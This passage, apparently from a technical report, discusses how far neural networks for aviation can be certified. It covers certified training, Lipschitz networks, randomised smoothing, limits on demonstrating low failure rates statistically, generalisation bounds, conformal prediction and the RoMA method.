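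Certified accuracies under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can't be compared directly, because the two norms allow different changes to an image. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image. Within an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, all of them can change by up to two brightness levels at once, which gives an ℓ2 distance of up to 111/255. Within an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, one number can change by up to 36 levels, or every number by up to about two-thirds of a level.

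### Training on interval bounds

The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training. For each training image, a program searches for a small change that raises the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. The search can miss the worst change, so adversarial training does not guarantee that the network is robust.

Certified training works with an upper limit on the error. The training program passes the whole range of allowed images through the network by interval arithmetic and computes the error for the worst scores within the resulting bounds. Current methods mix this with adversarial training:

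loss = (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_bounds

For two classes, the standard error measure is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the score of the right class minus the score of the other. If a network gives a runway image 2.0 for "runway" and 0.5 for "no runway", m is 1.5 and the error is 0.20. If the interval bounds show only that the "runway" score stays above 0.9 and the "no runway" score stays below 1.4, the worst-case m is −0.5 and the error is 0.97. Training reduces this worst-case error too. Once the worst-case m rises above zero, the bounds prove that no allowed change to the image can alter the answer.

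Training a network to be provable with interval bounds lowers its accuracy because the bounds are loose, and each layer widens them in proportion to the absolute size of its weights. To keep the bounds narrow, training has to avoid many of the weight patterns that an ordinary network could use.

The best results come from a small α. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) tests values of α from 0.0005 to 0.05 on small photographs in 200 classes. As α was lowered, ordinary accuracy kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first, then collapsed. The method's attack term trains the network to imitate a "teacher", a network of the same design that has already been adversarially trained.

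Oddly, training on tighter linear bounds consistently gives worse results than training on loose intervals. Melis and colleagues cite Jovanović and colleagues' explanation that the tighter bounds change more abruptly as the weights change, which makes the error harder to reduce in small steps.

### Networks that change no faster than their input

A function F is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If engineers know L for a network's scores, they can certify an answer after running the network once, without a verifier. Under the ℓ2 norm, the answer at x cannot change within this distance:

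radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L · √2)

The √2 is needed because a single change to the input can lower the highest score and raise the second-highest at the same time. If the scores are 3.0 and 2.2 and L is 1, the radius is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57.

Ordinary networks are nearly all Lipschitz too, but with a large and unknown L. Engineers can find an upper limit on L by multiplying the layers' constants. Ten layers with a constant of 3 each give a limit of 59,049, which shrinks the radius in the example to about 0.00001. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 reduced it to zero. The other network, with a known constant of 1, had a certified radius of about 0.24.

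To build such a 1-Lipschitz network, engineers give every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. ReLU units already satisfy this. For the weights, engineers use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. A penalty during training can make the weights approximately orthogonal. Engineers can also compute the weights from free parameters with a formula that always yields an orthogonal matrix, or restrict training to moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used that last approach to build 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion weights. Transformers are harder to adapt because attention, their central operation, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer that matches the certified radii of convolutional networks.

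The certificate depends on an accurate value of L. A common method for estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors of this general kind in a well-known method's reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius where attacks could still change most of the answers. LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic, which Brau and colleagues point out makes its constant depend on rounding throughout the process.

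### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing leaves the network alone and changes how engineers use it. They add random noise to many copies of an image, with standard deviation σ for each number, run the network on every copy and take the most common answer. If the winning class has probability p of coming up on a noisy copy, the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of:

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

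Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ at 0.5, a class that wins 99% of the time gives a radius of 1.16, and one that wins 90% gives 0.64. At 50% the radius is zero. Brau and colleagues show that this is also a Lipschitz certificate, because averaging over noise limits how fast the vote can shift as the input changes.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so engineers estimate it from a sample and use a cautious lower limit. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, used 10,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if the network gives the same answer for all 10,000 copies, the lower limit on p is 0.9993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.2σ.

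One in a thousand is a high error rate by aviation's standards, but lowering it reduces the radius only slightly when the vote is nearly unanimous. With 100,000 copies, lowering the error rate to one in a billion reduces the largest possible radius from 3.8σ to 3.5σ. Computing time is a bigger obstacle. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 images with up to 100,000 copies each took more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image. An aircraft could use fewer copies in flight, but it would still have to run the network many times for every frame.

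Ordinary classifiers perform badly on noisy images. Recent methods therefore remove the noise with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, and then pass the cleaned image to a classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the diffusion model often estimates the noise incorrectly, so the classifier receives a distorted image. They improved the results by training the classifier on especially bad cases.

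### Ordinary and certified accuracy compared

The table compares leading results for the three methods with the accuracy of strong networks that were not built to be provable. The CIFAR-10 comparison figure comes from a large transformer that Dosovitskiy and colleagues described in 2021, and the ImageNet one comes from a classifier used in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025).

| Test set | Norm and radius | Method | Strong ordinary network | Provable network, ordinary accuracy | Provable network, certified accuracy |
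|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Interval training | 99.5% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Interval training | 99.5% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz design | 99.5% | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 99.5% | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 88.6% | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt | 88.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
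| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | Smoothing | 88.6% | 79% | 74% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | Smoothing | 88.6% | 79% | 64% |

The comparison puts interval training at a disadvantage, because researchers test it on a small network with seven layers. Melis and colleagues reached 89.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a network of the same design and no certified training. Compared with that result, making the network provable lowers accuracy by about 11 percentage points at 2/255 and about 36 at 8/255.

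Their teacher networks help to separate the accuracy lost to robustness from the accuracy lost to provability. At 2/255, the teacher classified 88.7% of ordinary images correctly, and 72.4% of all images withstood a strong set of attacks, but a leading verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not prove robustness for any of the first ten. The provable network scored 79.2% on ordinary images, 68.4% under attack and 65.1% certified. Making the network robust therefore lowered ordinary accuracy by about one point, and making it provable lowered it by a further nine points or more. Ten images are weak evidence that the teacher can't be proved robust on any image, but the result agrees with what other researchers report about adversarially trained networks.

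Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that one pair of accuracy figures is not enough to judge a training method, because developers can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy and vice versa. They searched automatically for the best training settings and mapped the whole range of trade-offs. At a radius of 2/255, one older method reached 82.0% ordinary and 64.1% certified accuracy, well above its published results. At 8/255, plain interval training, the oldest method they tested, was still among the best, so progress at that radius has stalled. They also found that researchers commonly choose their settings on the same images they use for the final test. When they chose settings on separate images instead, the results were nearly always worse, so published figures for interval training are probably somewhat too high.

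LipNeXt's 92.7% on CIFAR-10 depends on a large network, with 512 million weights, and on training with artificially generated images as well as real ones. A version half the size, trained without the generated images, reached 85.0% ordinary accuracy and 73.2% certified accuracy.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that an ℓ2 guarantee can be converted into a smaller ℓ∞ guarantee, which allows one comparison across norms. For CIFAR-10, the conversion divides the radius by √3072, or about 55. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, which covers every ℓ∞ change up to 1.95/255. Interval training certifies 65.1% of images at almost the same ℓ∞ radius, but its accuracy on ordinary images is 13 points lower.

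On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1, smoothing certifies almost three times as many images as LipNeXt. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so the true figure could be about ten percentage points higher or lower, but that is far too little to close the gap. Smoothing does better largely because it can use almost any classifier, including a transformer with extensive pretraining. But its certificates have a small chance of being wrong, while LipNeXt's have none apart from rounding errors.

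The loss also depends on the difficulty of the task. On handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, Melis and colleagues' method reached 99.3% ordinary accuracy and 98.5% certified accuracy, while the teacher reached 99.5% ordinary accuracy. An aircraft function that only has to find a runway could be anywhere between digit recognition and ImageNet's thousand-category task in difficulty.

### Whether the loss is inherent

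*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a problem in which some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong cue, a number that equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak cues, say 10,000, each equal to 0.03 times the class plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak cue is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

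An attacker who can change every number by 0.06 can reverse all the weak cues, and their average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong cue survives because 0.06 is small compared with 1, so a classifier that uses only the strong cue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on this problem, any classifier with an error rate of δ on ordinary examples has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack. For example, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary examples is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

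Photographs do seem to contain such weak cues. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained networks on images whose labels looked wrong to people because they matched only tiny changes added to the images. The networks still did much better than chance on ordinary photographs.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that image classes are far enough apart to avoid a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes differ by 0.21 in the ℓ∞ norm, or about 54 of 255 brightness levels. Changing each image by up to 8 levels narrows that gap by at most 16. A classifier that assigns every image to the nearest class could therefore be perfectly accurate and robust to changes of that size.

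The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, random noise makes the classes overlap, so no classifier can be perfect, even without an attacker. Yang and colleagues assume that the classes stay apart for all images, including those nobody has collected. This is plausible for classes such as frogs and aeroplanes, but it doesn't show how to build a perfect classifier. For example, a program that gives each image the class of the nearest training image classifies every training image correctly, but fewer than half of new CIFAR-10 photographs.

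Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) make a similar case for 1-Lipschitz networks in *Pay Attention to Your Loss*. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, dividing all its scores by 1,000 gives a 1-Lipschitz function that makes the same decisions, because a classifier's decision depends only on which score is highest. Requiring a constant of 1 therefore loses no accuracy in principle. But the division also shrinks the margins a thousandfold, so the requirement alone gives no useful guarantee. Accuracy is lost when developers demand large margins, which they do through the error measure used in training.

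*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2020) proved that for any continuous function and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box of inputs are within that tolerance of the function's true range. So if an accurate and robust classifier exists, some network matches it closely and can be proved robust with interval arithmetic. A year later, *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, by the same three researchers, showed that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness requirement on those points that interval arithmetic cannot prove. The two results are compatible because in the first, the network is chosen to suit a given tolerance, while in the second, the requirement is chosen after the network is fixed.

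The possibility theorem doesn't provide a way to train such a network. Its proof starts from a known function, which engineers don't have for camera images. The proof also builds the network from small bumps on a grid. With only ten steps along each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the grid would have 10³⁰⁷² cells. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* that no efficient general construction exists, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Training avoids the grid by adjusting the weights of a moderate-sized network in small steps, but these steps aren't guaranteed to produce the kind of network the theorem describes.

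More data and computing power reduce the loss, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy. They also cite a study of adversarial training, which offers no proof. The best network in that study withstood attacks on 74% of images after 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The researchers estimated that reaching the plateau of about 90% would take 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

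In theory, some accuracy loss is unavoidable where classes overlap, but nobody has shown that this explains much of the loss in the table. The gap between LipNeXt and smoothing on ImageNet suggests that much of it comes from current designs and training methods. Whether the loss could be avoided in principle matters little to a project that needs certification now, since developers can only use the networks they know how to train.

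### Whether small pixel changes matter for safety

All these figures concern tiny changes to an image chosen by the worst possible adversary. Brau and colleagues note that such changes rarely arise by chance. For a simple linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images, random noise typically has to be about 55 times as large as the worst-case change to alter the answer.

Changes in weather and light are much larger. If a thin cloud clears and every number in an image of 224 by 224 pixels rises by ten brightness levels, the image moves an ℓ2 distance of 15. The largest ℓ2 radius in the table is 1, and ten levels also exceed the largest ℓ∞ radius, so none of these guarantees would cover the change.

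A locally robust answer can also be wrong. Certified accuracy excludes wrong answers, which researchers can identify because they know the correct answer for each test image. Nobody knows the correct answer in flight, where a wrong answer can still have a large certified radius.

Deliberate attacks are the strongest reason to care about worst-case changes. But an attacker who can adjust every pixel by two levels has access to the camera's data and could replace the whole picture. An attacker without that access would more likely shine a laser at the lens or paint a false marking on the ground, which changes a few parts of the image a lot.

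Valentin's ETH Zürich thesis, *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2022), finds a significant gap between academic methods and what certification requires. Valentin studies a network that estimates an aircraft's sideways offset and heading from a picture of the runway. The thesis separates the picture's "content", meaning the offset and heading, from its "style", such as the time of day or which runway it shows. The useful guarantee would be that the estimate ignores style and responds correctly to content. A limit on pixel changes is a poor substitute because a change of style can alter almost every pixel, while a dangerous change of position may alter only a few.

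Provable training therefore makes a camera function less accurate on every frame in return for protection against a rare kind of failure. The trade-off is better when the inputs are measurements with known errors, as in collision avoidance or estimating a bearing's remaining life. If the bearing estimate changes by at most two hours per unit of vibration, and the sensor is accurate to within five units, sensor error can shift the estimate by at most ten hours. The accuracy figures above all come from photographs and handwritten digits, so they do not measure how much accuracy a network would lose by providing this guarantee.

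## How low a failure rate can evidence establish?

When engineers can neither specify a network completely nor prove it correct, their main evidence is how often it fails on data. According to Premise 5, no feasible amount of data can show a low enough failure rate. Whether that is true depends on how low the rate has to be.

Suppose a component fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, engineers set this chance to 5%:

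(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, engineers can state with 95% confidence that the component's failure rate is at most about 3/n. For 300 trials, that limit is 1 in 100. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher than 1 in 100, fewer than one such 300-trial test in twenty would end without a failure. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. If the test includes one failure, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two failures it rises to about 6.3/n.

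The rule also works for hours of operation. The table applies it to the FAA's ceilings, first for one system running continuously, then for a hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fleet Rushby uses to derive the 10⁻⁹ figure.

| Class of failure condition | Ceiling per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system | Fleet of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 4 days |
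| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 10,000 years |

Premise 5 is therefore true for catastrophic and hazardous failure conditions, false for minor ones, and debatable for major ones. It is also false for many components that have less strict requirements than the whole system. For example, Pai's sign detector is allowed to miss at most one sign in 5,000 taxi operations, and 15,000 independent operations without a miss would show that it meets this limit.

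The rate for catastrophic failures is too low to measure, even in hindsight. The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of failures predicted over the life of all aeroplanes of a type, divided by their total flying hours. Rushby's fleet flies about 10⁷ hours before it retires. If the failure never occurs in that time, we can conclude only that its rate was probably below 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

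For a network that processes camera images, n is also much smaller than the number of images. Frames from the same landing are not independent trials, because they share the same runway, weather and light. If the detector tends to get whole landings right or wrong, a million frames from 1,000 landings give an n close to 1,000, and the limit is 3 in 1,000 landings rather than 3 in a million frames.

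### The same limit in ordinary software

NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made this argument before deep learning, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

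Butler and Finelli then looked for shortcuts. One is to run the tests faster than real time, which helps if the system receives few inputs. A system that receives one input a month needs about 14 million test inputs, which take 16 days at ten per second. But a flight-control program already receives ten or more inputs per second in normal use, so testing it at that rate saves no time.

Another shortcut is a reliability growth model. Testers run a program until it fails, correct the error and start again, then extrapolate from the increasing time between failures. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six experimental programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six corrections. The model predicted that testers would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target. Finding the last error would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years,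 depending on the program. Butler and Finelli also rejected multiplying the failure rates of separately written versions, because nobody can show by experiment that the versions fail independently.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that correcting errors improves a program less over time, because errors that cause frequent failures show up early and those that remain rarely cause failures. They cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the errors each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new error, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

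Corrections to a network are a more serious problem. A programmer who corrects one line can often show which other parts of the program the change affects, but retraining a network on its failures usually changes a large share of its weights. The network may then behave differently on images it used to get right, so strictly speaking n goes back to zero.

Littlewood and Strigini also looked at the problem from a Bayesian point of view, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no useful information, they found that the chance of running for another t hours without a failure, after t₀ hours without one, is:

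t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. Rushby, in *Explaining Certification*, applies similar reasoning to the Airbus A320 family, taking its record as 10⁸ hours without a catastrophic software failure. On that evidence alone, the chance of another 10⁸ hours without one is about 50%. Even the record of one of the most widely used airliners would not justify much confidence that its software will continue to avoid catastrophic failure, unless there were other reasons to trust it.

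Computers are much faster than in 1993, so testers can now run huge numbers of simulated cases. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a review of the debate, accepts that this raises the limit on how much reliability testing can demonstrate, but points out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the program that checks the test results is correct. People usually supply the answers used to check a perception network. If they mislabel one image in a thousand, a network that matches every label in a set of a million images is wrong on about a thousand of them.

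Littlewood and Strigini reject the fixed limits that others have read into their work, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The failure rate that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. As a practical guide, Rushby considers random testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴ per demand in *Aircraft Software Certification*.

### Whether the reply from ordinary software carries over

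Airliners nevertheless fly with Level A software that nobody has tested for three billion hours. Authorities accept it because its developers followed DO-178C. The standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the reason, which is that available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The maker of a network could therefore object that authorities should not demand a measurement they have never demanded for other software.

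Littlewood and Strigini report that some engineers use the infeasibility argument to defend certification without measurement. They disagree. In their view, the older DO-178B required a very low failure probability but accepted an insufficient method because nobody could prove that software met the requirement. They think good practice, such as reviews, tests and proofs, is evidence that a program may be perfect, because it is meant to remove every error, but not that an imperfect program fails less than once in a billion hours.

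This is the idea of possible perfection again, and a formula shows why it matters so much. Let q be the probability that the software has no dangerous errors, and p its chance of failing in any hour if it does have some. The chance of n hours without a failure is:

q + (1 − q) · (1 − p)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not. If an authority can justifiably be 99% sure that the software has no dangerous errors, it can conclude without measuring p that the chance of a fleet never suffering a software catastrophe is at least 99%, however long the fleet flies.

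The reply works for networks only if q is well above zero. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues think this unlikely for real-world tasks, because failures of trained models are too easy to find. They also divide a model's error into three parts. The first arises because training did not find the best weights, and the second because even the best weights for that design would make mistakes. The third remains for any model, because some inputs have no single right answer. If two people disagree about whether a blurred shape is a pedestrian, no classifier can match both labels.

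When q is zero, only the second term remains. A network that causes a dangerous failure once in a million hours has a 90% chance of running for 100,000 hours without one, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of running for the 10⁷ hours of Rushby's fleet without one.

For some networks, q may be reasonably high. If a small lookup table corrects a collision-avoidance network's few errors, the network and table together match the specification in every listed situation, so the reply applies to them as it does to ordinary code. A perception network might also make mistakes on single images and still never cause a dangerous failure, if the rest of the system can compensate for them. In that case, q describes the whole system, and the network's error rate alone doesn't determine it.

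Past success is also weaker support for networks than for ordinary software. Ordinary airborne software has decades of service, but Littlewood and Strigini caution that this record supports a new product only if it closely resembles the old ones. Even then, if a development method has succeeded in all of n projects and an observer had no prior opinion of it, the chance that it will succeed in the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes, the chance of failure is still one in 22. Methods for developing safety-critical networks do not yet have a comparable series of successes.

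### Combining prior confidence with operating hours

Conservative Bayesian inference combines confidence from development with evidence from hours without failure. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend a complete set. In the conservative version, the engineer states only a small part of this prior, such as "I am 90% sure that this program has no dangerous errors". The calculation then assigns the remaining 10% to whichever failure rates give the most pessimistic prediction.

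If the program has run for t₀ hours without a failure, its chance of running for at least another t hours is:

(q + (1 − q) · e^(−λ(t₀ + t))) / (q + (1 − q) · e^(−λt₀))

Here λ is the failure rate per hour if the program has dangerous errors, and the calculation uses the λ that makes the result smallest. A program with a very high λ would almost certainly have failed already, and one with a very low λ would be unlikely to fail in the next t hours, so the worst value is in between.

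With q at 90%, the chance of surviving another period as long as the first is at least 97.4%. For a period ten times as long, it is at least 92.7%, and it never falls below 90% however long the period. The observer without prior information gets 50% and 9% for the same two periods. A moderate amount of testing can therefore justify a cautious start of service, and the hours flown in service can then justify further service.

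For a network that certainly makes some dangerous errors, q is zero and this version gives no useful answer, so the engineer has to state a belief about the failure rate instead. Suppose the requirement is at most 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, and the engineer is 90% sure that the network's rate is 10⁻⁹ or less. The most pessimistic assumption for the other 10% is a rate just above 10⁻⁷, which breaks the requirement but is the least likely to show up as failures in testing. Under that assumption, about 7.5 million hours without a failure would raise the confidence that the network meets the requirement to 95%. The 3/n rule alone would need 30 million hours.

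The saving depends entirely on the prior. An engineer who is 50% sure needs nearly 30 million hours, as under the 3/n rule. An engineer who is 90% sure that the rate is below 10⁻⁷, but can't say how far below, gains nothing from any number of failure-free hours, because in the worst case the true rate is just below or just above the limit, and those two rates produce almost the same record.

Littlewood and Strigini had already noticed this difficulty. In one of their examples, observers want a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand, so they must essentially believe in the million hours before the test begins. The method makes such a belief explicit, so that an authority can question it. But a belief that a camera network fails less than once in a billion hours still needs a basis. The obvious basis is data, which is missing according to the infeasibility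 argument.

### Generalisation bounds

Generalisation bounds, from machine-learning theory, are another way to turn data into a guarantee. Such a bound is a mathematical upper limit on how much worse a model can do on new data from the same source than on the data already seen. Bensalem and colleagues show that if each input is weighted by how often it occurs in service, the error rate on new data equals the probability of failure on demand used in the safety standard IEC 61508.

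The simplest bound takes two steps. For one fixed model and n independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the true error rate exceeds the observed one by more than ε. That chance is at most e^(−2nε²). But training picks one model out of N possible ones, and it picks one that does well on these very examples. To be safe, the bound has to allow for an unlucky result on any of the N, which multiplies the chance by N. Setting the total to δ and solving for ε gives:

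gap ≤ √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has N = 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln N is about 22 million. With a million training examples and δ at 5%, the bound allows the error rate on new data to exceed the training error rate by up to √11.1, or about 330 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, the bound is correct but too loose to be useful.

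The bound is tighter for smaller networks. The network of 2,751 weights that could replace a landing-gear warning has an ln N of about 61,000, so its gap is at most 17 percentage points with a million examples and at most 5.5 with ten million. Tighter bounds replace the count of all possible settings with a measure of the trained network's complexity, such as the size of its weights or how far engineers can compress it.

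EASA wants applicants to provide such bounds, so it had several tested in MLEAP, a two-year project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The project used three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and reproducing the ACAS Xu tables. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) reports that the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks, which gives some confidence that performance on the test data will persist. For deep networks the bounds were inconclusive. The report also warns that some measures based on the size of the weights give better values to networks that generalise worse.

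A separate test set avoids most of this problem. If engineers freeze the network before they look at the test images, N is 1. A million independent images then limit the gap to 0.12 percentage points, whatever the network's size. But developers often compare several networks on the same test images and keep the best. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, warn that this invalidates the guarantee unless it is carefully controlled. If developers choose among 1,000 networks and count all of them in N, the limit rises to 0.22 points.

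Deep networks therefore have usable error bounds, provided that the test images are numerous, independent and fresh. But a small gap between the measured error rate and its bound doesn't make the error rate small. A network that misses 2% of runways in the test may have a proven limit of 2.12%. Even if it makes no errors on n test images, the best available limit is 3/n.

### Conformal prediction

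Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to each of a network's answers, wide enough to contain the truth at a chosen rate. It isn't meant to show that the network is accurate. For example, a network might estimate how far an aircraft is from the runway centreline. Engineers collect 999 calibration images that they did not use in training, run the network on each and sort the sizes of its errors from smallest to largest. If the 990th is 4 metres, they report every future estimate as "plus or minus 4 metres".

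The true position will then lie inside the margin at least 99% of the time. The proof makes no assumption about the network. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among the combined errors, so it has a 99% chance of being among the smallest 990.

Very low failure rates again require very many examples. To guarantee that a margin fails on at most one image in a billion, engineers need at least 999,999,999 calibration images. With fewer, only an infinitely wide margin can guarantee that rate.

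The guarantee is also an average over all landings, so it can hide failures in rare conditions. If one landing in a hundred takes place in fog, a margin that is right in all clear weather and wrong in all fog still meets the 99% target, but gives crews landing in fog no protection. Engineers can calibrate separately for fog, but only if they have thought to treat it as a separate case and have enough images of it. They then face the same problem with fog at night or fog over snow.

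The 99% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 images, the rate for a single set typically varies by about 0.3 percentage points, so a system's actual rate may be 98.5%. Consecutive frames of one landing also tend to fail together, so a margin that is wrong in 1% of frames could be wrong throughout one landing in a hundred.

Within these limits, conformal prediction is useful. The width of the margin gives the rest of the system some information about how far to trust an estimate. For example, a guidance computer can reject an estimate whose margin is wider than the runway. Galibert and colleagues recommend conformal prediction, along with simulation and statistical tests, as a supplement to generalisation bounds, which is a reasonable role for it at error rates of a few per cent.

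### RoMA and gRoMA

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage certification process for AI systems, aimed at aviation's failure-rate figure. An authority first announces an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer then uses two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the system meets the limit. Neither tool needs access to the network's weights.

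RoMA examines one input at a time, such as a photograph of a pedestrian:

1. It makes many copies of the photograph and changes each at random, within the permitted range.
2. It runs the network on every copy and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, it rescales them with a standard transformation and tests again.
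4. From the mean and spread of the curve, it calculates the probability that a random change would push the score of a wrong answer over a set threshold.

gRoMA extends this to a whole category. It draws a random set of pedestrian photographs, applies RoMA to each one that the network classifies correctly, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error of the average.

The normal curve in step 4 makes very low probabilities seem possible to estimate. If testers only counted failures, they would need billions of copies to find an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹. With the curve, they can estimate the mean and spread from perhaps a thousand copies, then read off the probability of a score six standard deviations above the mean, which is about 10⁻⁹.

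But a thousand scores rarely reach much beyond three standard deviations, so the test in step 3 mostly checks the middle of the curve. Suppose one change in 10,000 makes the model miss the pedestrian. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 90% chance of including no such change. The scores could then fit the curve well and give a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, although the true probability is 10⁻⁴. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to a false certificate. They also report that scores from language models often fail the normality test when the changes are typing errors, which removes the formal guarantee.

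The best evidence for RoMA is a comparison with exact results. For ACAS Xu networks with 300 units, an exact method can calculate the true failure probability by dividing the input space into regions. RoMA's estimates differed from the true values by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes. The exact method took hours, and it timed out on slightly larger networks. In a test on typing errors in text, RoMA estimated a robustness of 94.44%, compared with a true figure of 94.61%.

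Agreement within one percentage point is good accuracy for measuring robustness of around 94%, but it is almost no evidence of accuracy at a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, because one percentage point is 10⁻², ten million times the target. If the true failure probability were 0.5% and RoMA reported 10⁻⁹, the two would still agree within one percentage point. Testing RoMA at the level where Levy and Perl want to use it would require comparing its estimates with exact failure probabilities near 10⁻⁹, and looking at the ratio of the two figures instead of the difference.

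The averaging step has a limit of its own. Levy and Perl note that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples they need for a limit of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, but they do not give the number. It is at least:

n = ln(100) / (2 · (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs

At a million photographs per second, this would take about 73,000 years. The inequality requires more trials than necessary for rare events because it allows for much more variation than a tiny failure rate can produce. With 4.6 in place of 3, the 3/n rule would give the same confidence after 4.6 billion trials without a failure.

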